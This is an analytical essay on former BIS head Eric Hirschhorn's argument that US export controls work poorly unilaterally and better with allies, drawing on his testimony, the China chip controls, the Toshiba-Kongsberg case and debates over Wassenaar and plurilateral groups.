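# Eric Hirschhorn on whether export controls work, alone and with allies

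## Hirschhorn's career and the US export control system

An export control is a legal rule that forbids sending an item or know-how abroad, or requires a government licence to do so. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls on lower-level military items and on dual-use items, meaning goods, software or technology with both civilian and military uses. Eric Hirschhorn, a Washington lawyer, headed BIS from April 2010 to January 2017. He first worked on export controls in the late 1970s, and for much of the time since he has argued that a country usually gains little from restricting its technology when it acts alone.

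For most of those years, few people outside the field paid attention to export controls. Kevin Wolf, Hirschhorn's assistant secretary at BIS, recalled the field as "a relatively obscure regulatory compliance area" in his Senate testimony of February 2023, excerpted as *Export Controls More Effective and Less Counterproductive*. He said China and Russia had since made it central to world politics.

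### From the Carter administration to BIS

Hirschhorn came to export controls by chance. The National Academy of Public Administration's table of his posts, *Eric Hirschhorn*, lists him as a legal services lawyer, an aide to Representative Bella Abzug and then chief counsel to a House subcommittee. In the FreightWaves interview *Talking Trade with former BIS chief Eric Hirschhorn*, he recalls looking for work in the winter of 1976–77 because his boss had lost a Senate race. Someone passed his résumé to the incoming Carter administration, which put him on the staff reorganising the government's trade and foreign affairs agencies. There he worked on the bill that became the Export Administration Act of 1979. In 1980 he moved to Commerce as deputy assistant secretary for export administration, a job he held for about a year and a half and lost because Carter was defeated.

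From 1981 to 2010, Hirschhorn practised law at Winston & Strawn and its predecessors, where he advised clients on export and embargo rules, among other things, according to the American Law Institute's *Eric L. Hirschhorn*. In 1986 he also became executive secretary of the Industry Coalition on Technology Transfer (ICOTT), a group of trade associations whose member companies exported controlled goods. By 2001 ICOTT's four members included the Semiconductor Industry Association and the trade body for makers of chip-making equipment, as a letter in the *Record of Comments* (2001) of the Bureau of Export Administration, as BIS was then called, shows. Part of his job was to tell the government what exporters disliked about its rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Record of Public Comments* (2009) lists a 20-page comment he sent for ICOTT in April 2009, less than a year before he took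 charge of the agency, in an inquiry into whether US controls led foreign manufacturers to avoid American parts.

Hirschhorn said in the interview that he kept BIS friendly to exporters and wanted "compliance, not scalps". But he also told his agents to go after individuals. In private practice, he said, clients with a difficult case had nearly always asked whether the government would do that. When a company is fined, it passes the cost to shareholders and the salesman keeps his commission, but a salesman who could lose his export privileges or go to prison has more reason to be careful. During Hirschhorn's tenure, the number of licences BIS issued rose from about 20,000 a year to about 40,000, and the wait for a licence fell to around two weeks. Its annual budget rose from about $74 million to about $112 million, though he still thought the agency was short of money.

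The main project of those years was Export Control Reform, an Obama administration effort to simplify a system split between departments. The State Department licensed weapons and military equipment on the US Munitions List, while the Commerce Department licensed dual-use items. Hirschhorn (2011), in *Export Controls, Arms Sales, and Reform*, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the goal was one licensing agency, one list, one computer system and one body to coordinate enforcement. The administration achieved a narrower change, moving thousands of less sensitive military items, mostly parts and components (his examples included brake pads), to the Commerce list, where exporters could ship them to 36 close allies under looser rules. The State Department had been granting licences for these exports anyway, one purchase order at a time. By January 2017 officials had worked through 18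 of the 21 Munitions List categories. The single agency never came about, and in the FreightWaves interview Hirschhorn was still arguing that BIS could take over the rest of the Munitions List.

### How a control works

A control begins with an entry on a list, which for items under BIS is the Commerce Control List. For legal reasons each entry has to be precise, so it describes an item by its technical parameters. Hirschhorn gave his fullest account of the system in testimony at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 18 July 2019, printed as *Export Control Reform Implementation* (2020). He explained that Commerce could not just tell companies not to send "advanced materials technology" to China, because neither an exporter nor a jury could tell what such a rule prohibited. He told FreightWaves that officials deciding what to list first consider how sophisticated a technology is and how useful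 it is to a military, then its civilian uses and foreign availability.

Foreign availability means whether a buyer can get a comparable item from another country. In 2001, for example, the pump maker Goulds Pumps told the Bureau of Export Administration that other countries sold pumps like its own. It added that the government had approved every one of its licence applications in ten years, but that approval often took more than ten weeks when customers wanted delivery in four to six. As an official, Hirschhorn tried to build foreign availability into the control lists. Under the plan he described to the House in 2011, items with a critical military use and almost no source outside the United States would need a licence for every destination. Controls would loosen in steps as foreign sources increased, and items could eventually be removed from the list.

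An exporter who wants to send a listed item to a restricted destination applies to BIS for a licence. Commerce, Defense, State and Energy may all review the application, and in practice they review nearly every one. Hirschhorn told the Senate Banking Committee that each department has an equal vote and that a change to the lists needs near-consensus among the four. He rejected the charge that Commerce routinely overrules the Pentagon. The reviewers ask whether the buyer is reliable, whether the stated use is believable and whether the buyer's country can be trusted.

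The government can therefore allow a product to be exported in one case and refuse it in another. At the 2019 hearing, Senator Pat Toomey raised the case of Lycoming, a Pennsylvania company that makes piston aircraft engines to a decades-old design. Hundreds of its engines were flying in manned aircraft in China, but the government refused a licence when Lycoming sought to supply the same engine for a Chinese unmanned aircraft, said to be for delivering packages. Hirschhorn suspected that the refusal resulted from a combination of an international agreement on missile technology that also covers drones, China's practice of using civilian technology for military ends, and the ban on sales to the Chinese military that Congress enacted after the Tiananmen killings of 1989. He thought the system "largely" had the balance right, but said he could not tell whether it did in Lycoming's case.

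BIS also enforces the controls. Its agents investigate suspected violations, and its officers abroad visit buyers to check that the goods are where they should be. In 2011 it had officers in China, Hong Kong, India, Russia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Hirschhorn arrived partway through the 2010 fiscal year, in which BIS investigations led to 31 criminal convictions and more than $25 million in administrative penalties. In 2019 he described BIS as "one deep", meaning that if the engineer who reviews machine tool applications broke a leg, nobody else there could do the work.

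Some controls apply to a buyer instead of an item. The Entity List names foreign companies and other parties. Nobody may send them anything covered by the US export regulations without a licence, even goods that need no licence for other customers. BIS added the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei and 68 affiliates in May 2019. Hirschhorn ranked the list fairly low among the government's legal tools, since it carries no fine and, as he described the rules in July 2019, did not cover foreign-made goods outside the United States even when an American company sold them. He rated its informal effect higher, because banks and large companies screen their customers with software that includes the list, and many of them drop anyone it flags. By his account, a listing is usually meant to get a company to change its behaviour, and the company has a reason to cooperate only if it can earn removal.

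### Acting alone and acting with others

A unilateral control is one that a country imposes without matching controls by other suppliers. A multilateral control is one that countries agree on in an international group, and each member then puts it into its own law. Most of Hirschhorn's argument concerns the difference between the two, and he formed his views under two quite different multilateral systems.

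From 1949 until 1994, the United States and its allies restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. It had a single adversary and its members were mostly military allies, but exporters could still evade its rules. In the 1980s, companies from Japan and Norway conspired to supply submarine technology to the Soviet Union in violation of those rules, in what is known as the Toshiba-Kongsberg scandal. Hirschhorn is the guest on *The Cold War scandal over export controls*, a January 2023 episode of the podcast Trade Talks. The episode also covers how the scandal nearly derailed an American effort to loosen controls that were too strict.

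The Wassenaar Arrangement followed in 1996. Its roughly forty members agree on lists of conventional arms and dual-use items to control. Three narrower groups deal with nuclear supplies, missiles, and chemical and biological weapons. Nova Daly, a former Treasury official who testified beside Hirschhorn in 2019, pointed out that each member still decides for itself whether to grant a licence for a listed item. A company in a strict country can then lose sales to a rival in a lenient one, and governments that see this happening become reluctant to use their powers. Items on a multilateral list can therefore still reach the buyers that the controls were meant to stop, a problem that Hirschhorn's testimony mostly passed over.

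The current US export control law is the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) of August 2018. Before it, the 1979 act that Hirschhorn had worked on repeatedly expired, and presidents kept the controls in force through annual declarations under emergency powers. ECRA made BIS's authority permanent. It states a preference for multilateral controls and requires officials to consider the effect on the economy fully before imposing any control. They must also weigh human rights, whether the technology is widely available from foreign sources, and how a control would affect American competitiveness. When BIS decides on a licence, it must consider whether refusing it would significantly damage the US defence industry, and whether approving it would move production that the industry needs out of the country.

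ECRA also orders the government to find and control emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security and not yet controlled. Emerging technologies are new and foundational ones are established, though the law does not define foundational technologies further. For both, officials must consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and whether the control would limit its spread. The act discourages unilateral controls but does not forbid them, and it lets officials decide how much weight to give each factor.

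### His statements and his interests

Hirschhorn is the lead author of *U.S. Export Controls and Economic Sanctions*, a handbook for practitioners. Oxford University Press published the fourth edition in 2022. His arguments about policy are in shorter pieces. The earliest listed here is a 1989 law review article with Joseph Tasker, *Export Controls: Toward a Rational System for Everyone Except Toshiba, with All Deliberate Speed*. In an October 2003 paper for a US Army symposium on military sensors, he warned that tight controls were about to push that industry abroad. His page at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, lists a May 2020 report on foreign students and technology transfer.

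| Date | Statement | His position at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Article with Joseph Tasker | Private lawyer, ICOTT secretary |
| November 2001 | ICOTT letter to the Bureau of Export Administration | Private lawyer, ICOTT secretary |
| October 2003 | Paper on military sensors | Private lawyer |
| May 2011 | Testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee | Head of BIS |
| 2018 or later | Interview with FreightWaves | Former official |
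| July 2019 | Testimony and written answers to the Senate Banking Committee | Former official with some private clients |
| May 2020 | Report on foreign students for CSIS | Former official |
| January 2023 | Podcast with Trade Talks | Former official |

Only the podcast came after the October 2022 chip controls on China. It is mainly about the Cold War and ends with some lessons for allied coordination.

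The right-hand column matters because his argument suits exporters. In 2019 he told the senators that he gave "some export control assistance to private clients" but that his comments were personal opinions only. His connection to exporters goes back at least to 2001, when he signed a letter for ICOTT that compared unilateral controls to damming half a river. He repeated the comparison at the 2019 hearing and attributed it to someone he had once heard. His claim that strict controls drove research abroad in the 1990s is also based partly on what clients told him.

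A second reason for caution is that Hirschhorn's positions on export controls and economic strength both suit exporters. The 2001 letter counts economic strength as part of national security, and on that ground calls for the government to drop controls that hurt American business. In 2019 he opposed using controls to strengthen America's economic position against China. The two positions are compatible, though, and ECRA itself treats economic harm as a reason to limit controls. He was also not a detached judge of ECRA, which he praised warmly to the committee. By his own account, ECRA came about because he and others had persuaded the sponsors of a companion bill on foreign investment to strengthen the existing export control system instead of setting up a rival list of sensitive technologies.

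Still, Hirschhorn did not always take the exporters' side. He asked Congress for more money for enforcement and made it a policy to pursue individuals. He helped develop the case against ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company that broke US sanctions on Iran. In 2019 he condemned the idea of easing such penalties in exchange for farm sales, although ZTE's American suppliers stood to gain from leniency. In office he also saw licence applications and the intelligence behind them, which most trade lawyers do not see. He is a good source on how the system runs, but his claims about how controls affect industries and adversaries need evidence from people who were not his clients.

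## What it means for a control to work: delay, denial and timing

People who disagree about whether export controls work often disagree about what a control is for. A government may want to deny an adversary an item permanently, or only to delay an acquisition it expects to happen eventually. It may want to keep its own forces' equipment better than the adversary's, whatever the adversary acquires. Or it may refuse a sale as a moral statement, knowing that the buyer can go elsewhere. The same control can succeed by one standard and fail by another.

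### Four standards of success

Denial is the simplest to check, because it has failed once the adversary has the item, whether by purchase, theft or its own engineering. Delay is much harder to measure, because nobody can observe when the adversary would have fielded the technology without the control. If it first does so in 2030, the delay is the gap between 2030 and that unknown year. Analysts can measure a lead in quality, at least roughly, by comparing both sides' equipment at the same point in time. But the lead also depends on how fast each side improves, so a country that stops innovating will lose it however strict its controls are.

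Hirschhorn said the aim of export controls was to keep American military equipment better than that of adversaries. In 2019 he told the Senate Banking Committee that BIS's job was "the other side of the coin" from the Defense Department's. The Pentagon makes sure that American soldiers carry the best equipment, he said, and BIS makes sure that their adversaries "do not have the very best". By this standard, the controls work even if China has drones, radar and computer chips, as long as the American versions are better.

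People often attribute to Hirschhorn the view that controls slow a determined adversary but cannot stop one. This is a reasonable inference from his stated aim. He accepted that governments loosen controls on chips as the chips age and lose military value, and he wanted officials to review the lists regularly as technology changed. Since he expected items to come off the lists, he was not trying to keep them from China forever. But he gave the senators no estimate of how long a control delays an adversary.

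Alan Estevez, who ran BIS under President Biden, made the case for delay in June 2026, when he told The Wire China that export controls are "a time-based tool". He said they put up barriers that slow an adversary, but the effect wears off, and a control has no further use once the adversary can build the same thing. Critics sometimes judge such a policy by the standard of denial. Wired-Gov's April 2026 expert comment, *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip*, says the chip controls aim to slow Chinese AI, but objects that they will not on their own prevent China from developing advanced AI. That may well be true, but the controls could still slow China's progress.

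For chips, the Biden administration wanted more than Hirschhorn had asked for. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said in a September 2022 speech that in advanced logic and memory chips the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible". Kevin Wolf, Hirschhorn's former assistant secretary, called the speech "a transformational document" in the interview *New Chip Export Controls and the Sullivan Tech Doctrine with Kevin Wolf*. If the goal is that China should not have the very best, a control has done its job once China is clearly behind, but if the goal is the largest possible lead, there is always a case for controlling the next chip down.

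When Senator Sherrod Brown asked about China's surveillance of the Uyghurs, Hirschhorn answered that some of the tools governments use to violate human rights are basic or general-purpose, and that many countries sell them. Refusing to export the American versions "may make an appropriate statement", he said, but would have "little or no practical effect on the target government". He did not treat this as a reason to keep selling. When Senator Elizabeth Warren asked whether the government should restrict sales to the Xinjiang police, he replied that it had often restricted particular buyers and that ECRA's language on human rights gave it ample authority. That October, BIS put Xinjiang's Public Security Bureau and eight Chinese technology companies on the Entity List.

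### Too early or too late

According to Hirschhorn, a government can control a technology well only for a limited period. Before that period, officials cannot write the rule, because a technology with no specific use yet has no technical parameters to put on a list. To show that the law requires such precision, he cited *United States v. Davis*, a Supreme Court decision less than a month old. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote in that decision that "a vague law is no law at all," and the Court struck down a clause of a federal gun law for vagueness.

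Hirschhorn advised watching an emerging technology until its military or intelligence uses became concrete, then controlling those uses, with allies if at all possible. Two steps BIS had just taken show the difference. In November 2018 it asked for public comment on 14 broad categories of emerging technology, including artificial intelligence, robotics and hypersonics. None could serve as a control list entry as written. In May 2019 it controlled five narrow items the Wassenaar members had agreed on, including a type of underwater transducer and a form of cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers. Hirschhorn suspected that later controls on emerging technologies would look like the May items, and he was "uncertain" whether the wider search ECRA had ordered would produce much.

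While officials wait for a technology's military uses to become clear, however, companies go on selling it and know-how spreads. Hirschhorn wanted technologies controlled "as early in their development as practicable", which is sensible, but an official cannot tell from this standard when that moment has come.

He saw the opposite danger with foundational technologies, that the government would act too late, when others already sold them. He thought so partly because he assumed that "foundational", which ECRA leaves undefined, meant widely available. If it does, hardly any foundational technology is worth controlling. Senator Mike Crapo asked whether there was any foundational technology that was not already widely available. Hirschhorn replied that officials would have to look for technologies that were useful to China, essential to American security and not widely available elsewhere. Chipmaking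 equipment is one example. Factories have used it for decades, but only a few countries make the advanced machines, and Estevez said in 2026 that China had "definitely not" reached parity in them.

Hirschhorn gave the senators the example of computer chips. China wanted cutting-edge chips for its military, he said, but could not obtain them legally because of tight multilateral controls. It also wanted large volumes of chips several generations old, mainly for consumer products. The multilateral groups had relaxed or dropped their controls on these because members no longer saw much military use for them. The United States could reimpose its own controls on older chips, but China would then buy them elsewhere, even though it preferred American technology for its reliability. Controls on the newest chips would therefore keep them from the Chinese military, while US controls on older chips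 would mostly shift sales to other countries.

Hirschhorn described export controls as keeping cutting-edge chips from China, but those controls did not cover the chips that officials later came to worry about most. In August 2022 the Biden administration privately told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell China its two leading AI chips, the A100 and the H100, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025). Hirschhorn's advice to wait for concrete military uses helps to explain the gap, because companies sold these chips for ordinary data centres and their military value was still mostly a forecast.

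The timing of the 2022 decision fits his scheme better. Officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could acquire H100s and while China's ability to make its own chips was still limited. By then they could describe the chips precisely, and China had no good substitute.

But a precise rule also lets a manufacturer design a product that falls just within it. The October 2022 controls barred Nvidia from selling the H100 to China, so it quickly developed the slightly less capable H800, which it could legally sell there. Gregory Allen of CSIS told a House panel that the government did not close this gap until October 2023, which gave Chinese buyers a year to stock up, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Should Make Better Use of Chip Export Control Authorities* (2025). Hirschhorn was right that the law requires a clear line, but officials have to keep redrawing it when products change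 quickly. Allen said that BIS's budget had shrunk, adjusted for inflation, since the controls began.

Nazak Nikakhtar, who was acting head of BIS in 2019, drew the opposite lesson about older chips. In Export Compliance Daily's *US Is Late to Export Controls for Legacy Chips* (2023), she agreed that the United States was late, but argued that a latecomer has to act broadly because it has already given up "a whole ecosystem". She was worried about Chinese overcapacity in older chips. Countering that is largely an economic aim, and Hirschhorn did not think export controls should serve it. His practical objection also still applies to her argument, since broader American rules do not stop a buyer who has other suppliers.

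### The piston engine and the AI model

The refusal to let Lycoming supply its old piston engine for a Chinese drone is hard to reconcile with Hirschhorn's stated aim. Senator Pat Toomey said an official had suggested that an American company could not sell the drone project even a screwdriver. Toomey argued that the danger in drones lies in their software, sensors and remote controls. Air China already flew Boeing jets with far more sophisticated technology, and a state-owned Chinese aircraft maker was among the buyers of the same engine.

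Although Hirschhorn defended the system as a whole, he conceded that a single sale like this one might not endanger national security, and that the missile agreement probably should no longer cover drones. But he said American policy was "not to do anything that will assist the Chinese military", and that only Congress could change that.

This is a much stricter standard than keeping the very best from an adversary. The engine was decades old and not the very best, and the refusal could not deny China an engine that hundreds of its aircraft already used. It might have delayed the drone if no other engine would fit, but nobody at the hearing said so. The better defence of the refusal is that a flat rule against helping the Chinese military is easier to apply than a fresh judgement about each part. Such a rule also matches Hirschhorn's preference for controlling military uses instead of whole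 technologies. But the refusal probably did little to achieve the aim he gave at the start of the same hearing.

Artificial intelligence raised the opposite problem, because it was new and most of it was hard to put on a list. Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown University researcher who testified beside Hirschhorn, divided it into data, the algorithms a system follows to learn from that data, and the computing power it needs to do so. He thought export controls were poorly suited to data, because companies already guard their datasets, and secrecy rules and contracts protect them better. He thought controls were even less suited to algorithms, because researchers usually post their advances online and decades of experience had shown that attempts to control the export of computer code were "usually futile".

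That left computing hardware. Buchanan cited an OpenAI estimate that the computing power behind leading AI systems had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Chips are easier to track than code because they are physical objects. He concluded that if export controls had any role in AI, it would be to control this hardware, and probably also the machines that make specialised AI chips, in cooperation with allies. The October 2022 rules took much the same approach.

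AI chips pass Hirschhorn's test of precision because officials can describe a chip by its performance. Controlling them fits less well with his advice to control applications. The same chip can train a shopping assistant or a system for picking military targets, so controlling it restricts much civilian work to limit military uses. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much computing power matters to military AI, which Hirschhorn did not discuss.

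Buchanan had not ruled out controls on "the most powerful" algorithms, though he doubted that a list could keep up with them. In June 2026 the Trump administration placed similar export controls on two new models from the American company Anthropic, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut off access to them, according to Masnick (2026), in *export controls*. A company can shut off access to a model that runs on computers it controls, but it cannot recall one that users have already downloaded, so Buchanan's doubts about controlling code still hold for published models.

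### Have the chip controls delayed China?

Estevez said the 2022 controls were meant to slow China's development of AI for military use, and he believes they did. He told The Wire China that China cannot make chips comparable to the best American designs, partly because it cannot get the equipment. Its companies have to link larger numbers of weaker chips, with poorer software, so they pay more and use more electricity. He said the Chinese themselves call access to high-end computing their biggest shortfall. Huawei announced in April 2026 that the latest model from the Chinese company DeepSeek would run on Huawei chips, but Estevez thought this concerned using a finished model more than training a new one. Some reports suggested that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on restricted Nvidia chips.

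His account is plausible and specific about how the controls hurt. But he was judging his own policy, he no longer saw the intelligence he had seen in office, and he did not say how large the shortfall was.

Smugglers also evaded the controls. The government was indicting people for smuggling the H200, a newer Nvidia chip, on the day President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it to China. Estevez, who would not have allowed those sales, doubted that smugglers could supply as many chips as Chinese developers need. But he admitted that BIS's roughly 175 agents could not stop someone from buying a chip legally in a third country and smuggling it onward. In CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026), former Commerce officials alleged that the department had failed to act on evidence of smuggling. If they are right, the number of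 prosecutions is a poor guide to how many chips were smuggled.

Estevez worried more about remote access. A Chinese company could legally rent time on restricted chips in a foreign data centre without importing any. The government did not address this for four years, until the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) in November 2026. The rule restricts exports to overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion, but exempts American companies that meet reporting requirements.

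Critics of the controls often point to the performance of Chinese AI models. The Wire China's interviewer told Estevez that Chinese AI companies were level with their American rivals by some measures, and that although the gap might have widened recently, they were not years behind. Estevez answered that officials had never expected a huge gap and had wanted to keep it as large as they could. Anyone who expected the controls to deny China advanced AI has to count this as failure, but the comparison is much less conclusive for someone who expected delay.

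If China were three months behind, that gap alone would not show what effect the controls had. China might have been level without them, in which case they delayed it by three months. It might have been three months behind anyway, because American companies started earlier or spent more, in which case they did not delay it at all. Or the controls might have pushed China into efforts it would not otherwise have made, and so helped it narrow what would have been a five-month gap. Estevez rejects this last possibility, arguing that long before 2022 China had already planned to become self-sufficient.

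The gap is also a poor measure of how far the controls limit computing power, because a developer that is short of chips can still put most of them into one excellent model. It may then have too few left to serve many customers, run many experiments or equip an army, but benchmark scores do not measure any of that. Chinese developers can also study published American research, which chip controls do not restrict. And the gap reflects controls that the government ran much more loosely than their designers intended, given the H800 sales, the smuggling and the rented data centres.

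Better evidence would be how much computing power Chinese developers have, what they pay for it, and which projects they have shelved for lack of it.

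## Why Hirschhorn thinks controls need allies

Officials can aim and time a control well and still see it fail because the buyer finds another seller. This was Hirschhorn's main reason for wanting allies. He returned to the argument several times in his 2019 evidence to the Senate Banking Committee, and it has three steps:

1. Companies in several countries can supply most of the technology that the United States might restrict.
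2. If the United States refuses to sell, the buyer switches to one of those companies.
3. The American company therefore loses the sale, and the buyer gets the item anyway.

An invented example shows how much rests on the second step. Suppose American companies supply 60% of the machine parts that a Chinese industry buys, and the US government bans those sales. If suppliers elsewhere can replace 90% of the American parts, the buyer ends up with 6% less than before, while the American companies lose everything they were selling to it. Their loss is the same however much their rivals can replace, but the buyer's loss varies widely:

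| Share of American supply that rivals can replace | Buyer's loss, as a share of its total supply | American companies' loss of sales to this buyer |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6% | All |
| 50% | 30% | All |
| 10% | 54% | All |

If the rivals' governments adopt the same control, their companies can replace less of the withheld supply and the buyer loses more. The buyer's loss usually shrinks over time, because a rival that can replace only 10% of the supply in the first year has gained customers and a reason to expand.

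Hirschhorn thought most established technologies were near the top of this range. The United States "ordinarily isn't the only potential source", he wrote, so cutting China off might hurt American companies and workers more than it hurt China. Senator Mike Crapo asked at the hearing what would stop a European or Japanese company from replacing an American one as the supplier. Hirschhorn repeated the comparison from his 2001 letter, that unilateral controls are "like damming half a river", and said he would avoid them "except in special circumstances". He did not say what those circumstances were, but the most likely case is the bottom row of the table, where hardly anyone else can make the item.

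### How he would win allies over

Hirschhorn told Senator Catherine Cortez Masto that the United States had had "great success" for 70 years in persuading allies when the subject was military security or weapons of mass destruction. The obstacles he saw were allies' suspicion that Washington used controls to help American companies and their fear that American exporters did not bear an equal share of the harm. He insisted that administrations of both parties had "truthfully denied" using controls to help American companies. But allies act on what they believe, so he advised giving them no new grounds for suspicion and limiting controls to military, intelligence and foreign policy aims.

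This is why he resisted using controls against Made in China 2025, China's plan to lead in industries such as robotics, aerospace and new materials. He accepted that Chinese subsidies put American companies at a disadvantage, and he called the idea "tempting" and the problem "a real dilemma". But he doubted that allies would follow if the United States restricted technology for economic reasons, as some people argued they would, because the allies held a traditional view of what export controls are for. He also feared that they would "think twice" about the military controls they already supported. If he was right, an economic control could fail and also weaken the military controls that work.

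He objected for similar reasons to bargaining over controls in trade talks. He said colleagues in the Obama administration had been tempted to do it and that he had "resisted them successfully". He told Senator Elizabeth Warren that he could not rule out every such trade, but that it would take an extraordinary case. He argued that bargaining encourages violators, endangers soldiers and undermines respect for the law.

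Bargaining also gives allies evidence for their suspicion. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), by the political scientists Lind and Mastanduno, in April 2025 the Trump administration restricted sales to China of chip-design software and of Nvidia's H20, a chip made to comply with earlier limits. By August it had allowed those sales again, reportedly in return for looser Chinese controls on critical minerals. If Washington asks Dutch or Japanese officials to give up sales for security, they could reasonably wonder whether it would trade away its own controls.

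Hirschhorn was less sure how much ordinary rudeness to allies matters. When Senator Kyrsten Sinema asked whether the first Trump administration's rhetoric on trade could lose it allied help against China, he said he was "of two minds". He thought governments mostly follow their interests, but that poor treatment would sometimes discourage an ally from helping.

### Nova Daly's case for acting alone

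Daly, the former Treasury official who testified beside Hirschhorn, agreed that controls work better with allies. But he thought China had created "a singular period in time", and he was much more willing than Hirschhorn to act without them. He would impose a unilateral control where he saw clear economic and national security concerns, especially if the United States held a choke point or its allies refused to act. He also wouldn't automatically exempt a technology because other countries sold it.

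He also rejected Hirschhorn's distinction between economic and military aims. "National security is also economic security," he told Senator Chris Van Hollen, because a stronger economy pays for a stronger military. Congress had already made technological leadership a security concern in the law on foreign investment. Under its policy of military-civil fusion, the Chinese government was trying to merge the country's technology and defence industries so that commercial gains could become military ones.

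The last point is the best part of Daly's case, because it is hard to say which Chinese industries contribute nothing to the country's army. It is also hard to know where controls should stop. Lind and Mastanduno recall a 1976 Pentagon report that argued for controlling even ordinary commercial computers, because using them would improve the Soviets' "cultural preparedness" to exploit advanced technology. By that reasoning almost any export is a security matter, and allies that sell a lot to China have little reason to accept it.

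Daly had no good answer to the supplier-switching problem. When Crapo pressed him on it in writing, he replied that the United States should work with its allies, and conceded that foreign companies had always made sales at the expense of American companies subject to controls. His two conditions for acting alone are very different. If the United States holds a choke point, few rivals can fill the gap and the control hurts the buyer. If allies refuse to join, their companies are free to sell, and Hirschhorn's objection applies.

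### Toshiba and Kongsberg

Getting allies to agree is only part of the task, as the United States learned from the best-known breach of CoCom's rules. In the early 1980s a Soviet trade organisation with KGB links wanted machines that could cut smoother, quieter submarine propellers. It approached a small Japanese trading company, which approached Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Toshiba. CoCom members had agreed not to sell the Soviet bloc any machine tool that could move along three or more axes at once. According to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014), Toshiba Machine sold four nine-axis machines in April 1981 for $17.4 million. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company, supplied the computer controls and software.

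Both companies lied when they applied to their governments for permission. Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry that it was sending a simpler two-axis model to a civilian electric power facility in Leningrad. Kongsberg told the Norwegian authorities that its controls were for that simpler machine. Four more machines followed in 1983, disguised as drilling equipment. Accounts differ on who uncovered the sales. In one, it was an employee of the trading company who had tried to blackmail his colleagues. In another, it was the US Defense Department, which had noticed that Soviet submarines were getting quieter.

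Japan then barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, and Norway shut down the Kongsberg trading company. By then the machines had been working in Leningrad for years. Nobody knew how large the damage to the US Navy was, and estimates range from $1 billion to $100 billion.

Toshiba Machine at first refused the Soviet requests. Lind and Mastanduno report that it changed its mind after learning that French companies were already selling similar equipment in breach of the rules. The French government excused these sales by saying that the machines were only "slightly above" the limit and that CoCom "did not work very well" anyway. France's part is more worrying than the dishonesty of the two companies usually blamed for the sale. It means Hirschhorn's argument about switching suppliers applies inside an alliance too, because a company that expects its rivals to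 cheat has little reason to turn down a sale.

The scandal also nearly derailed the American effort to loosen excessive controls, as Hirschhorn explained on Trade Talks in 2023. Weak enforcement abroad can thus strengthen the case in Washington for the broad controls that allies dislike.

CoCom's wider record is mixed. In the 1970s its members granted one another thousands of exceptions a year, some at the request of the United States. One American company got permission to sell the Soviets machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably helped them improve their missile guidance. The Pentagon calculated that Soviet theft and purchases cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later, though the controls may have helped to preserve the remaining lead. In a separate estimate in 1978, Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's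 export control effort, said that controls on the Soviet electronics sector had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. Lind and Mastanduno attribute the lead more to the Soviet economy's poor use of the technology it obtained.

They also think CoCom had the easier job. Its members shared an adversary, and the Warsaw Pact accounted for at most a tenth of their trade. China, by contrast, is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and it can retaliate by withholding minerals their industries need. This is a problem for Hirschhorn's optimism, because much of the 70-year record of success he cited comes from the Cold War.

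### Why Wassenaar is no longer enough

Hirschhorn wanted the United States to work through the existing multilateral groups wherever possible. He admitted that winning agreement there was "difficult, time-consuming work". The Wassenaar Arrangement decides by consensus, so any of its 42 members, including Russia, can block a change to its lists. The five items he offered in 2019 as a model for controlling emerging technologies had all needed Russian consent.

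Since 2022 Russia has blocked proposals to update the lists. Lind and Mastanduno add that Russia has used the group's information exchanges to gather intelligence. The controls already on the lists remain and cover some of the most important chipmaking equipment, including the most advanced machines for printing circuits on silicon. But it is hard to agree on new controls in the group, and Hirschhorn's advice on emerging technologies depends on agreeing on them quickly.

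The groups' narrow mandates would remain a problem even without Russia. Wolf (2021), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, said that the groups exist to stop the spread of weapons and the items needed to make them. With rare exceptions, they have no mandate to deal with strategic competition, technology leadership, or China's military use of widely available commercial products. Most allies' export control laws have the same limits, so an ally that wanted to copy an American control might lack the legal power to do it.

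Wolf agreed with Hirschhorn that unilateral controls are usually "eventually counterproductive", though both allowed exceptions. Hirschhorn would keep the purposes of export controls narrow because allies accept those purposes, but Wolf wanted the United States to define its new security concerns about China precisely and then persuade allies to widen their laws to match.

### A smaller group of suppliers

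Wolf's proposed forum was a small group of close allies whose companies make the technology in question. Specialists call the resulting controls plurilateral, meaning that a few supplier countries agree on them outside the established groups. To stop a buyer from switching, the United States needs only the governments whose companies could replace the American goods, rather than 41 other governments. For advanced chipmaking equipment, that mostly means Japan and the Netherlands.

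A group this small can agree more quickly, but it has no permanent body, common list or settled rules. In 2022 Wolf and Emily Weinstein of Georgetown University proposed a more formal successor to CoCom among technologically advanced democracies. Lind and Mastanduno advise against it. They argue that a formal body would force countries such as South Korea to choose publicly between the United States and China, and some might decline. It would also tempt Washington to add aims such as human rights and supply chains, on which its partners agree less. They would rather keep the list of controlled items short, which is close to Hirschhorn's view, but they are more pessimistic than he was about whether any administration can resist lengthening it.

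### Acting first from a choke point

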